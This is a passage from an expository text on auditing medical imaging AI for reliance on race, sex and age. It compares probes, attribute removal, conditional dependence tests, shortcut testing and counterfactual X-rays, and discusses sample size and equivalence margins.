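Once the image is known, the artificial diagnosis does not depend on race, so every rejection beyond the expected 5% comes from the lost information or the regressions. Running the same test with both embeddings in the conditioning set helps separate the two causes. A good result applies only to the kinds of information the first encoder keeps, and the test would not detect a detail that both encoders miss.

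### A test for objects without coordinates

*Conditional Independence Testing for Random Objects via Generative Models* (Zhang, Yang and Shao, 2026) proposes a test that does not need a pretrained encoder. It applies to any objects with a suitable distance defined between them, such as networks or probability distributions. The procedure calculates the distance between every pair of objects, finds coordinates that reproduce these distances, and keeps only the leading coordinates. Neural networks then learn to generate realistic values of each tested variable from the coordinates of the conditioning object. These generated values replace the regression predictions in a statistic similar to KCI's.

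The distance must be of negative type, meaning it behaves like a squared straight-line distance in some space, possibly an infinite-dimensional one. Ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of numbers qualifies. The combined errors for the two tested variables must also shrink fast enough that *n* times their product goes to zero. Those errors include the loss from dropping the less important coordinates of the conditioning object. Keeping more coordinates reduces this loss, but the later coordinates are harder to estimate accurately.

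In a simulation with 2,000 observations and a conditioning variable of 100 numbers, the new test rejected true null hypotheses 7.5% to 7.8% of the time, depending on how many coordinates it kept for the two tested variables. Two other tests rejected them every time. With 4,000 observations, the new test's rate fell to about 6%. However, the tested variables depended on the 100 numbers only through their sum, a far simpler relationship than the one between an X-ray and a diagnosis.

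Zhang and colleagues did not test images, for which the condition on dropped coordinates would be hard to defend. If an auditor measures the distance between two X-rays pixel by pixel, the leading coordinates will mostly reflect large differences, such as overall brightness or the patient's position. A small effusion may affect only coordinates that the test drops. The auditor could instead give the networks an embedding from a pretrained encoder, in place of the simulation's 100 numbers, and drop nothing. The test would then condition on the embedding rather than the X-ray, and any information the encoder had discarded could again produce a false rejection.

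## Telling what a model encodes from what it uses

A classifier can encode a patient's sex without using it, as in the earlier example where the number tracking sex had zero weight. Real embeddings mix such information together, but a classifier can still ignore part of the mixture. Let *d* be 1 for an ill patient and 0 for a healthy one, let *a* be 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and suppose the embedding consists of two numbers:

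$$E_1 = d + a, \qquad E_2 = d - a$$

A disease classifier with weights (1, 1) on the two numbers, *d* + *a* and *d* − *a*, computes 2*d*, and a sex classifier with weights (1, −1) computes 2*a*. Both classify perfectly, and both rely equally on the two numbers. But the disease score does not depend on sex, so checking which numbers have large weights would not help the auditor either.

Glocker and colleagues contrast this situation with one where disease and sex also overlap in the output, so that any rule for predicting one partly predicts the other. The auditor needs to know which situation applies.

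### Probes

To probe a trained network, the auditor freezes it and replaces its final prediction layer with one trained to predict the attribute. Gichoya and colleagues used such a probe to argue that disease classifiers risk relying on race.

Glocker and colleagues checked what such a result is worth by probing four networks for race on CheXpert. Each figure is the AUROC for telling one group from the other two:

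| How the network was trained | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| To detect disease, on all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| To detect disease, on White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| To classify everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Not at all (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The ImageNet network was not trained on X-rays, so it cannot have learned race as a shortcut to disease, yet its features predicted race as well as those of the disease classifiers. For sex, all three trained networks gave AUROCs above 0.90. Auditors who report a probe result should therefore also report the same probe on an ImageNet network and an untrained one. Without those baselines, readers could wrongly attribute the probe's 0.78 to what the classifier learned from disease labels.

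Glocker and colleagues compare the probe to a diagnostic test with 100% sensitivity and unknown specificity. A linear probe's sensitivity is below 100%, because it can miss a U-shaped dependence.

Probes have found demographic information almost everywhere researchers have looked, so a positive result reveals little about any particular model. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, the published version of Yang and colleagues' study, reports such information in models for radiology, dermatology and ophthalmology. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, a linear probe on a chest X-ray model recovered sex, age and race better than three experienced radiologists judging the same 480 images.

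### Looking further inside the network

Glocker and colleagues added three checks to the probe. The first was the resampling described earlier, which matches the race groups in age and disease prevalence. On CheXpert, it lowered the false positive rate for "no finding" in Black patients from 23% to 20%, the same as in the other groups. A difference remained for pleural effusion, with an AUROC of 0.85 for Black patients, 0.87 for White patients and 0.88 for Asian patients, so the classifier does seem slightly worse at detecting effusion in Black patients. Resampling can identify gaps that need an explanation, but it can't show whether the model's use of race explains them.

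They also tested each classifier on the other hospital's patients. On the Boston data, the classifier trained at Stanford had a false positive rate of 25% for Black patients, the same as the classifier trained in Boston. This suggests that the make-up of the test set explains the rate, though the two classifiers could have learned the same shortcut.

The second check used a network trained to predict disease, sex and race together. Its final features predicted race with an AUROC about 0.17 higher than the probe's, but its disease detection did not improve. Some improvement might be expected if race were useful for detecting disease. There would also be no improvement if the classifier already used race fully, but then the probe should have predicted race about as well as the joint network did.

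The third check was to plot the embeddings along the directions in which they varied most. In the joint network, sex dominated the first direction, disease the second, and race the third and fourth. In the ordinary disease classifier, the plots showed no obvious pattern for race or sex, but younger patients clustered with the "no finding" cases. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* used similar plots to compare a general-purpose chest X-ray model with a CheXpert disease classifier, and found clear shifts between men and women only in the general-purpose model.

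Inspecting a plot settles little, because a weak relationship is easy to miss. When Glocker and colleagues ran statistical tests on the ordinary classifier, its output for effusion differed between Black and White patients (*p* = 0.00025). They seem right to conclude that they found no strong evidence that the classifier uses race, but cannot exclude a weak effect.

### Removing the attribute from the embedding

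Another approach is to delete the attribute from the embedding and measure how much worse the predictions become. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* did this for 24 attributes, including 20 diagnoses from hospital records, with 10 findings and six encoders. For each combination, the researchers regressed the attribute out of the embedding and trained a new disease classifier on the residuals. The measure of dependence is the drop in AUROC:

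$$\text{dependence} = \text{AUROC}(E) - \text{AUROC}(E_{\text{residual}})$$

| Attribute | AUROC of the probe | Average drop in AUROC for the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | below 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The attribute that was easiest to recover made almost no difference to the predictions. The strength of an attribute's association with a finding in the hospital's records explained 51% of the variation in the drops, and adding the probe result explained less than 1% more. Age was both easy to recover and strongly associated with the findings, and removing it produced a drop of 0.012.

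Removing race also did not make the classifiers perform more equally across race groups. The AUROC gap between the best and worst of the four groups was 0.071 before removal and 0.070 after. Some of that gap is probably noise from the smaller groups, since each group's average AUROC was between 0.752 and 0.767.

The regression removes only linear traces, so a more flexible classifier could still recover sex and race. More fundamentally, the procedure measures whether a classifier needs the attribute to perform well, which doesn't establish whether the original classifier uses it. For example, the original classifier might rely on signs of race that correlate with effusion. Without those signs, a newly trained classifier may do equally well by relying on the fluid itself, in which case the AUROC would not drop. If using race made the original classifier less accurate, the AUROC could even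 rise.

It might seem better to keep the original prediction layer instead of training a new one. But with Δ as the difference between the average embeddings of women and men with the same diagnosis, removing that difference changes the gap in their average scores, before conversion by σ, by exactly

$$w \cdot \Delta$$

This is simply the original gap in average scores, which the auditor could have calculated without opening the model.

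### Conditional dependence tests on trained classifiers

In *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features*, Reimers, Penzel and colleagues (2021) needed only the classifier's scores. Their method comes from *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks* by Reimers, Runge and Denzler. It tests whether the classifier's output still depends on a feature once the label is known. If it does, they infer that the classifier uses the feature.

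They applied it to skin lesion classifiers built from two successful designs. One design gave nine classifiers for melanoma and six for seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth. The other was an ensemble with a separate output for each of eight diagnoses, making 23 outputs in total. Some of the features they tested come from the ABCD rule, which dermatologists use to score a lesion's asymmetry, border, colours and internal structures. Others were sources of bias, such as the colourful patches that appear beside many moles in a study of children. In this archive, the patches appear only in images of benign lesions.

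The researchers ran three tests at the 0.01 level: partial correlation, the prediction-based FCIT and a kernel test. They counted a feature as used if at least two of the three were significant:

| Feature | Melanoma classifiers (9) | Keratosis classifiers (6) | Ensemble outputs (8) | Total (23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Border | 9 | 0 | 6 | 15 |
| Colours in the lesion | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
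| Patient's age | 9 | 6 | 5 | 20 |
| Patient's sex | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Skin colour | 2 | 6 | 6 | 14 |
| Colourful patches | 9 | 5 | 8 | 22 |

As a control, they tested four features that should hardly matter, such as the lesion's angle in the photograph and the handwritten digit its outline most resembles. They report only 2 positive votes out of 92, both for the image's position in the archive, although their results table appears to show a third, for symmetry about a random axis. Images from the same source have neighbouring positions in the archive, so some of these detections may be real.

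The three tests often disagreed, so the result for sex, 4 out of 23, is less reassuring than it looks. Partial correlation detected a dependence on sex in one output, and the kernel test detected it in 12. The kernel test may be more sensitive here, but it also detected a dependence in 12 of the 92 control combinations, where about one would be expected by chance. For the lesion's internal structures, partial correlation detected a dependence in 4 outputs and the kernel test in 20. Reimers and colleagues suggest that a lesion with many structures is harder to classify without looking more like any one disease. That would change the classifier's confidence but not which diagnosis it favors.

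When the feature is a demographic attribute $A$, Reimers and colleagues' method tests whether the model's score $S$ is independent of $A$ given the label $Y$ ($S \perp A \mid Y$), which is equalised odds for scores. If anything else in the image is related to the attribute among patients with the same label, a violation does not show that the model uses the attribute. Reimers and colleagues assume that they can separate an image into the feature and everything independent of it, but acknowledge that meaningful features usually overlap.

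Suppose the label distinguishes only melanoma from everything else, and a classifier gives ordinary moles an average melanoma score of 0.10 and keratoses 0.30, whatever the patient's age. Keratoses are more common in older people. If they make up 10% of the younger patients' harmless lesions and 50% of the older patients', the average scores are

$$\text{Younger: } 0.9 \times 0.10 + 0.1 \times 0.30 = 0.12$$

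$$\text{Older: } 0.5 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.30 = 0.20$$

The test would falsely indicate that the classifier uses age when it responds only to the lesion. Conditioning on the exact diagnosis would remove this false result, and also conditioning on site or camera would remove others. Detecting age in 20 of 23 outputs is therefore a good reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the classifiers estimate anyone's age.

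Memorised cases could also affect the ensemble's results, because its training data included HAM10000, the source of most of the test images.

### Shortcut testing

An experiment can give stronger evidence than a comparison of existing scores. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) varied how strongly a model encodes an attribute and checked whether its fairness changed. They count an effect of the attribute as a shortcut if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance.

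The procedure is:

1. Attach two prediction layers to one network, one for the disease and one for the attribute.
2. During training, update the shared part of the network with the disease gradient plus λ times the attribute gradient. A positive λ strengthens the encoding of the attribute, a negative λ weakens it, and zero gives an ordinary disease classifier.
3. Repeat the training with many values of λ and several random starting points.
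4. Freeze each network, probe it for the attribute, and measure the unfairness of its disease predictions.
5. Calculate the rank correlation between encoding and unfairness across all the networks.

Brown and colleagues trained 125 networks for each task, five at each of 25 values of λ. For cardiomegaly and race on CheXpert, with patients recorded as Black or White, networks that encoded race more strongly tended to have less equal error rates (correlation 0.469, *p* < 0.001). Some of the fairer networks were as accurate as the ordinary classifier, so reducing the encoding of race did not necessarily reduce accuracy.

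They also tested age, where the method has to cope with an attribute that is a genuine risk factor. In the NIH data, patients with effusion are on average about three years older than those without. The researchers made one version of the training set in which the difference was about 11 years and another in which the ages roughly matched. In the table, a positive correlation means that stronger encoding goes with more unfairness:

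| Task | Attribute | Correlation | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | Age | 0.224 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, age difference increased | Age | 0.668 | below 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Effusion, ages balanced | Age | −0.116 | 0.22 |
| Cardiomegaly | Race | 0.469 | below 0.001 |
| Acne, in a skin disease classifier | Age | 0.177 | 0.07 |

The effusion results are the best evidence that the method works, because the correlation rose and fell with a bias that the researchers controlled. They also show that encoding is a poor guide to fairness. Among networks from which a probe could predict age to within about nine years, error rates changed by 1.6% per decade of patient age in those trained on the balanced data and by 47% in those trained on the biased data.

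Brown and colleagues meant acne to be a counterexample. Patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than the others, and the network encoded age strongly and missed more acne in older patients. But fairness did not change significantly with encoding, so the researchers looked to other explanations, such as acne looking different in older people. That is plausible, but the correlation between encoding and fairness was 0.177 for acne. This is very close to the 0.224 that they took as evidence of a shortcut for effusion, and results this similar cannot support opposite conclusions with much confidence.

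The correlation of 0.469 for race does not measure how much of the unfairness would disappear without the encoding, and its p-value reflects variation between training runs, not between patients. Training more networks would make the p-value smaller even with the same test patients. Weakening a network's encoding of race may also remove traces of the scanner or the X-ray view, and those traces could be affecting the error rates instead.

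The main obstacle is the number of networks that must be trained. Each combination of disease and attribute took 125 networks and as many probes, so auditing three attributes and ten findings the same way would take 3,750 of each. The auditor also needs the training data and code, which a hospital that has bought a finished product rarely has. Even with them, the result describes the developer's training method rather than the particular copy of the model in use. Testing fewer settings would require less training, but Brown and colleagues warn that the correlation is unreliable unless the networks range from encoding almost nothing about the attribute to encoding it strongly.

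### Counterfactual images

The auditor can also change the image instead of the network. Ma, Quinzan and colleagues do this in *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging*. They generate versions of the same X-ray that differ in the patient's apparent race and test whether the classifier's predictions differ too. They first released the work in 2025 and published a revised version in *PLOS Digital Health* in August 2026.

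The property they test is counterfactual invariance. With *Z* as everything about the image other than the attribute, a classifier has this property if, for all values *a* and *a′*,

$$\mathbb{E}[D \mid do(A=a), Z=z] = \mathbb{E}[D \mid do(A=a'), Z=z]$$

The notation *do*(*A* = *a*) means setting the attribute to *a*, as opposed to selecting patients who already have that value. The method rests on three assumptions:

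- Every image is a function of the attribute and of other factors *Z* that are independent of it.
- It is possible to recover *Z* from the image.
- A diffusion model, a type of image generator, can learn both steps.

The researchers train the generator on X-rays with recorded race, and train another network to remove race from the generator's internal representation. The generator then produces an Asian, a Black and a White version of each test patient's X-ray, and the classifier processes all three. The researchers calculate one quantity from the classifier's output for the version with the patient's recorded race, and another from its outputs for all versions together. They compare the two quantities with a paired t-test, since by a theorem in the paper their averages are equal exactly when the classifier is invariant.

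Pairing makes small effects easier to detect because each patient serves as their own comparison. Suppose changing the version turns 30 of 1,000 predictions from no to yes and 10 from yes to no. The net change of 2 percentage points is about 3.2 standard errors in a simple paired test. If the two sets of predictions came from different patients and about 20% were positive, the same difference would be about 1.1 standard errors.

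Ma and colleagues ran their test on 1,000 classifiers of synthetic data and on 100 classifiers for each of two X-ray datasets, at the 0.05 level:

| Data | Biased models that the test flagged | Nearly invariant models that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 96.1% | 22.0% |
| CheXpert | 96.3% | 15.3% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 95.7% | 14.7% |

The false alarm rates are three to four times the nominal 5%. Part of the excess arises because the researchers counted a model as nearly invariant if setting the attribute left its expected prediction unchanged in at least 80% of cases. A model whose expected prediction changed in 15% of cases would be in this group, but flagging it would not be a mistake. In the simplest synthetic task, the rate fell to about 5%. The published averages do not show how often the test would flag a model that ignored race completely.

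The high detection rates on X-rays (96.3% and 95.7%) are also weaker evidence for the test than they appear, because the benchmark can share the test's errors. The researchers knew the attribute's true effect in the synthetic data, but nobody knows it for X-rays, so there they used the generator's own representation of *Z* to decide which classifiers were biased. Suppose the generator makes the lungs slightly too clear whenever it produces a Black version of an image. A classifier that ignores race will respond to the clearer lungs, and both the test and the benchmark will wrongly label it biased. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is a proxy and adds uncertainty.

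A better benchmark would use images whose bias is known in advance. *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence* describes a tool that generates brain scans with chosen bias effects and matching scans without them. Running the counterfactual test on such images would show its error rates without relying on the generator being examined.

### How good the generated X-rays are

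Ma and colleagues checked their generator with a separate race classifier, which recognised the intended race in 89% to 94% of the generated images. Networks they trained to tell real images from generated ones did little better than guessing, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.58. After the removal step, the score of a probe predicting race from the generator's CheXpert representation fell from 0.89 to 0.52.

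These results are useful, but none directly measures whether an effusion is still there, and no larger, after the change. Ma and colleagues recommend that radiologists inspect the images, and warn that the test could flag a fair model or pass an unfair one if the generator adds something that looks like disease or fails to separate race from the image's other features.

The assumption that *Z* is independent of race causes a more specific problem when a disease is more common in one group. In the MIMIC-CXR sample that Glocker and colleagues used, 27% of the X-rays from White patients and 16% of those from Black patients had a recorded effusion. If *Z* is independent of race and the generator reproduces both groups accurately, effusions must appear in 27% of the White versions and 16% of the Black versions of the *same* patients. At least 11 in 100 patients would therefore gain or lose an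 effusion when the generator changed their race. A perfect effusion detector that ignored race would change its output for those patients, and a test on enough patients would reject it. An auditor could reduce this problem by training the generator on data in which the groups have equal prevalence, or by holding both *Z* and the diagnosis fixed when changing race.

### What it means to change race in an image

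One can object that "the same X-ray, but of a Black patient" has no clear meaning, because race is a social category and not part of an X-ray. If the patient had reported a different race on a form, the image would be identical. But if they had lived as a member of another group, their health, their hospital and the reason for the scan might all have been different, and it would no longer be the same image with one thing changed.

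Ma and colleagues reply that they treat self-reported race as a social, political and legal construct. They describe the change as a "hypothetical and purely computational manipulation" that does not imply altering anyone's racial identity. This answers an ethical worry but does not settle what the result means. The generator changes whatever tends to accompany recorded race in its training data, which may include exposure settings and X-ray view as well as anatomy. A rejection therefore shows at most that the classifier responds to that combination of features. This can still matter to patients, since real images from the same hospital will have the same combination, but the right fix depends on which feature is responsible.

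*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) avoids some of the difficulty by changing one visual feature at a time. Its generator searches for the features that most affect a classifier's output and shows each one stronger or weaker. A panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists then discusses what each feature might be. One feature was underexposure, which was correlated with a chest X-ray classifier's predictions of abnormality. Underexposure is easy to understand, and a radiographer could produce it in a real X-ray. Lang and colleagues say that their method generates hypotheses and is not designed to establish causes, so the auditor would still have to test the feature on real images.

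Changing the hospital or scanner is also easier to interpret than changing race, because the same person could in principle be scanned on another machine. In *Evaluating Shortcut Utilization in Deep Learning Disease Classification through Counterfactual Analysis*, Vigneshwaran, Stanley and colleagues (2026) include imaging site, as well as sex and race, among the shortcuts that concern them.

### What each method requires

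| Method | Records | Access to the model | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Attribute | Embeddings | One small classifier |
| Removing the attribute | Attribute and diagnosis | Embeddings | A new prediction layer for each attribute and finding |
| Conditional dependence test | Attribute, diagnosis and confounders | Stored scores | None for the model itself |
| Shortcut testing | Attribute and diagnosis | Training data and code | 125 networks per task in the published version |
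| Counterfactual images | Attribute, to train the generator | Ability to run new images | An image generator |

An outside auditor who has only a spreadsheet of scores can run only a conditional dependence test. An auditor who also has permission to submit images can add the counterfactual test, which doesn't need diagnoses for the test patients and so avoids errors in their labels. A developer can run every test in the table. Shortcut testing is probably worth doing when a large gap remains among comparable patients and the developer is already prepared to retrain.

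With any of the five methods, an auditor can mistake a trace of the hospital for a trace of race. The auditor can make this less likely by running the probe or the counterfactual test within one hospital and one X-ray view, and by adding hospital and view to the conditioning set of a dependence test. In shortcut testing, probing every network for hospital and view as well as race would show whether changing λ also changed how strongly the networks encode hospital and view.

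## Reading a result and deciding what to do

Suppose an audit of an effusion classifier rejects the hypothesis that its scores are independent of sex, given diagnosis, hospital, view and age. The p-value does not show how much the dependence matters to patients or what caused it.

The auditor should first look for faults in the test. It may reject too often on data like these, which the auditor can check by running it with artificial values of sex. Wide age bands or a poor regression may have left some confounding. If the auditor conditioned on an embedding of the image, the encoder may have lost relevant information. If the test passes these checks, the remaining possible explanations are unrecorded confounders, label errors, differences in severity and the model itself.

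A failure to reject is just as ambiguous. There may be no dependence, or the sample may have too few patients to detect one. The test may also be unable to detect the kind of dependence present, as when the GCM misses a U-shaped relationship, or the conditioning set may include a mediator that masks a real disparity.

### How many patients an audit needs

When the true correlation between two residuals is *r*, the estimate from *n* patients varies around *r* with a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. A test at the 5% level rejects if the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To reject in 80% of samples, *r* itself has to be another 0.84 standard errors further out. The sample needed is therefore

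$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{r}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{2.8}{r}\right)^2$$

| Residual correlation | Share of the remaining variance it explains | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 90 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 800 |
| 0.05 | 0.25% | 3,100 |
| 0.015 | 0.02% | 35,000 |

The formula gives the number of patients, not images, needed to test a single correlation, such as when the GCM is applied to a score. Testing a whole embedding usually takes more patients. Kook and Lundborg's MIMIC test, in which race and effusion had a residual correlation of at most 0.015, used 181,342 records. *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings* (Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues, 2023) lists a MIMIC training set with the same number of scans, from 42,148 patients. Even with only 42,148 independent patients, a test of a single correlation would detect a value of 0.015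 about 87% of the time.

A correlation is easier to interpret when converted into a gap in error rates. If two groups are the same size and the false positive rate is around 10%, a correlation of 0.1 corresponds to a gap of 6 percentage points. If one group makes up only 5% of the patients, the same correlation corresponds to a gap of 14 points, so a small correlation can mean a large disparity when one group is small.

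In a large sample, even a very small difference can be statistically significant. With 50,000 healthy patients in each group, false positive rates of 10.0% and 10.6% typically give a p-value of about 0.002, although the difference is only six false alarms per 1,000 healthy patients. A much larger gap can go undetected when one group is small. Suppose a test set has 1,000 ill patients in one group and 40 in another, and the model detects 80% of the first group and 65% of the second. The model misses 15 more of every 100 ill patients in the smaller group, but a significance test would detect this gap only about half the time.

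Weber and colleagues' results show how little a p-value reveals about size. They trained classifiers on embeddings of MIMIC-CXR images and then regressed the predictions on age, sex and race. Ten more years of age raised the predicted odds of effusion by about half, while being female lowered the predicted odds of cardiomegaly by about 8%. Both p-values were below 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. (The regression did not hold the diagnosis fixed, so neither effect is necessarily a bias.)

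### Equivalence margins and multiple tests

The margin for an equivalence test should be based on the consequences for patients. If 10% of a group has the disease, a sensitivity 5 percentage points lower means five more missed cases per 1,000 patients examined. Clinicians and patients should decide whether that is tolerable before anyone sees the results.

An equivalence test at the 5% level passes if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin. This amounts to two one-sided tests, one for each direction in which the gap could be too large. If the true correlation is zero and the margin is *m*, an 80% chance of passing requires about $(2.93/m)^2$ patients, which is 860 for a margin of 0.1 and 3,400 for 0.05. If the true correlation is small but not zero, the test requires more patients.

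With a margin of 5 percentage points, an auditor could read these results as follows:

| 90% interval for the gap, in points | Reading |
|---|---|
| 0.2 to 1.0 | There is a gap, but it is too small to matter |
| −1 to 2 | There may be no gap, and any gap is too small to matter |
| −6 to 12 | The audit was too small to tell |
| 1 to 9 | There is a gap, but it may or may not be large enough to matter |
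| 6 to 14 | There is a gap, and it is large enough to matter |

Parikh and colleagues used a margin of this kind in their September 2026 study of demographic invariance. They tried to predict sex from a classifier's score among patients with the same diagnosis, and required the upper confidence limit of the AUROC to be at most 0.55. For edema, fluid in the lungs, the estimates from three training runs were 0.510 to 0.515, with upper limits of 0.540 to 0.545, so all three passed. For cardiomegaly, the estimates were almost identical, at 0.514 to 0.516, but the upper limits were 0.557 to 0.559, so all three failed. The cardiomegaly runs failed because of their wider intervals, which were probably due to fewer patients having the condition.

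Audits also tend to involve many tests. Checking three attributes, ten findings and three performance measures takes 90. The simplest remedy for false alarms, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 0.05 significance threshold by the number of tests. With 90 tests, the 2.8 in the formula rises to 4.3, so each test needs more than twice as many patients. An auditor can reduce the number of patients needed by naming a few main hypotheses in advance and treating the rest as exploratory.

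An auditor who claims that *every* gap is within its margin can run each equivalence test at the 5% level without correcting for multiple testing, because the claim requires every test to pass. But an auditor does need a correction to run 90 equivalence tests and highlight the ones that passed.

### What an audit report should state

| Item | Contents |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The hypothesis in symbols and in words, and whether the auditor chose it before seeing the results |
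| Patients | The number of patients and images in each group and stratum, and which patients the auditor left out |
| Conditioning variables | The reason for including each one, and the results with and without any that might be a mediator or collider |
| Embedding | The encoder, the length of the embedding, the training data, and whether training used the tested patients' images, reports or attributes |
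| Effect size | The gap or correlation with its confidence interval, overall and in each stratum |
| Power | The smallest effect that the test would detect 80% of the time, and the equivalence margin |
| Tolerance for lost information | If the test conditions on an embedding of the image, the largest false correlation that the auditor allows for |
| Number of tests | Every test the auditor ran, and the correction |

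For example, an auditor with data on 6,000 patients could report an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.036. For two groups of equal size with false positive rates near 10%, that is a gap of about 2 percentage points. The auditor should not calculate power from the observed effect, because this only restates the p-value.

The conclusion can depend on the tolerance. In the MIMIC test of race and effusion, allowing for a false correlation of 0.015 would make the GCM result non-significant.

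### The case against removing demographic information

Petersen and colleagues argue that removing information about race or sex from a model is the wrong goal, although developers often try to do so when they learn that their model encodes it. They distinguish two versions of this goal. Marginal invariance requires the embedding to have the same distribution in every group ($E \perp A$). Class-conditional invariance requires this only among patients with the same diagnosis ($E \perp A \mid Y$).

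If the embedding has marginal or class-conditional invariance, so do the score and decision computed from it. Marginal invariance imposes demographic parity, which reduces accuracy wherever prevalence differs between groups. The bound on the two groups' combined error rate still allows all the added error to fall on one group. Class-conditional invariance imposes equalised odds, which is easier to defend. But because it applies to the scores as well as the decisions, the scores can't in general also be calibrated in each group.

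Both versions can also force a model to treat similar patients differently. In the earlier severity example, 80% of the ill patients in group 1 and 40% of those in group 2 had severe disease, so an embedding that tracks severity will have different distributions among the ill patients in each group. To make the distributions match, the encoder could give half of group 1's severe cases embeddings typical of mild disease. Two equally severe cases would then get different embeddings because the patients belong to different groups. The encoder has to use group information to do this, which is what the developer wanted to prevent.

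Petersen and colleagues also point out that invariance is a property of a model on a particular dataset, so a model that is invariant on a balanced dataset may not be invariant on a hospital's patients. They add that a developer who wants equal error rates can pursue them directly, without forcing the score distributions to match.

### What happened when researchers enforced invariance

Parikh and colleagues, including Petersen, tested these arguments on five tabular datasets, on subjects such as income, credit and reoffending, and on two X-ray tasks from CheXpert, edema and cardiomegaly, with sex as the attribute. To widen the difference in prevalence, they deleted half of the positive images from women. This left edema in 21% of women's images and 31% of men's in the edema test set.

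They first trained ordinary classifiers. They then aligned the embeddings with fair normalising flows, networks that reshape the embeddings to make the groups' distributions overlap. They did this at three strengths, for both kinds of invariance, with three training runs each. To check the result, they trained several kinds of probe, including nonlinear ones, and reported the most successful. These are the averages for edema at the strongest setting:

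| | Ordinary model | Marginal alignment | Class-conditional alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for edema | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| AUROC of the best probe for sex | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Gap in the share of patients flagged | 15 points | 1 point | 5 points |
| Gap in error rates (equalised odds) | 10 points | 5 points | 2 points |
| Gap in positive predictive value | 8 points | 16 points | 13 points |
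| Gap in average error of the predicted risk | 1 point | 10 points | 7 points |

The last row shows a new bias most clearly. After marginal alignment, the average predicted risk was about 27% for women and 28% for men. This overestimated women's risk by 7 percentage points and underestimated men's by 3, whereas the ordinary model had been close to correct for both. Cardiomegaly followed the same pattern.

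Neither kind of alignment worsened equalised odds on the X-rays. For edema, moderate marginal alignment reduced the gap in error rates from 10 points to 2, and stronger alignment raised it to 5. Alignment probably first corrected an excess difference between the sexes and then overshot, because parity between groups with unequal prevalence requires unequal error rates.

Marginal alignment did more harm on the tabular datasets. It widened the gap in error rates in four of the five, with the largest increase in Dutch census data, from 5 points to 31, and it lowered AUROC by 0.07 to 0.19. Class-conditional alignment reduced the gap in four of the five and lowered AUROC by at most 0.03.

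The study is good evidence against marginal invariance where prevalence differs, though the researchers created the large differences by deleting cases. It is weaker evidence about perfect invariance, because no aligned X-ray embedding got close enough to chance to meet their criterion.

Popular removal methods did much worse. Domain-adversarial training (DANN) trains the encoder to prevent a second network from recognising the attribute. In the CheXpert experiments, probes still predicted sex after DANN with an AUROC of about 0.95, yet the gaps in error rates were only 3 to 4 points. In a smaller exploratory experiment, one method reduced linear probes to near chance, but nonlinear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.91.

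Smaller error gaps therefore do not prove that a method has removed the attribute. Parikh and colleagues suspect that some benefits reported for invariance in earlier work came from methods that only weakened the encoding of that attribute. They recommend limiting demographic information to the minimum needed for accurate prediction, rather than eliminating it.

### Why fairness did not carry over to other hospitals

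A correction can also work where the developer tests it and fail elsewhere. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, covering four findings, four attributes (age, sex, race, and sex combined with race) and six training methods, some designed to remove shortcuts. The corrections worked on MIMIC patients. For cardiomegaly, ordinary models missed cases at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults, and methods such as DANN closed the gap with little loss of AUROC.

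The team then tested the models on X-rays from other datasets. Models with a high AUROC on MIMIC also tended to have a high AUROC elsewhere, but fairness transferred inconsistently. For effusion and age, the correlation between a model's fairness gap on MIMIC and its gap elsewhere was 0.98. For pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so models that were fairer on MIMIC tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative for 5 of the 16 pairs of finding and attribute, and positive but below 0.5 for another three.

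To explain a change in fairness, Yang and colleagues split it into parts:

$$\text{new gap} = \text{old gap} + (\text{change in group 1} - \text{change in group 2})$$

One model, trained at Stanford to recognise X-rays with no finding, wrongly cleared ill patients there at rates that differed by only 0.1 points between the sexes. On the Boston data the gap was 3.2 points, because the rate had risen by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men.

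This calculation shows where the problem is but not what causes it. The two datasets differ in their scanners, but also in the share of images labelled "No finding", which is 40% in MIMIC-CXR and 10% in CheXpert. Case mix or labelling practice could therefore be responsible. An auditor could check by matching the test sets on disease and view before comparing them.

Yang and colleagues also looked for a way to choose a model before seeing data from the new hospital. On average across 42 combinations of dataset, finding and attribute, choosing the model that encoded the attribute least gave smaller gaps elsewhere than choosing the one with the smallest gap on MIMIC. The reported p-value, about 10⁻⁹⁴, greatly overstates the certainty. It seems to come from comparing two sets of 1,000 bootstrap resamples, in which case taking more resamples would make it smaller without adding any evidence.

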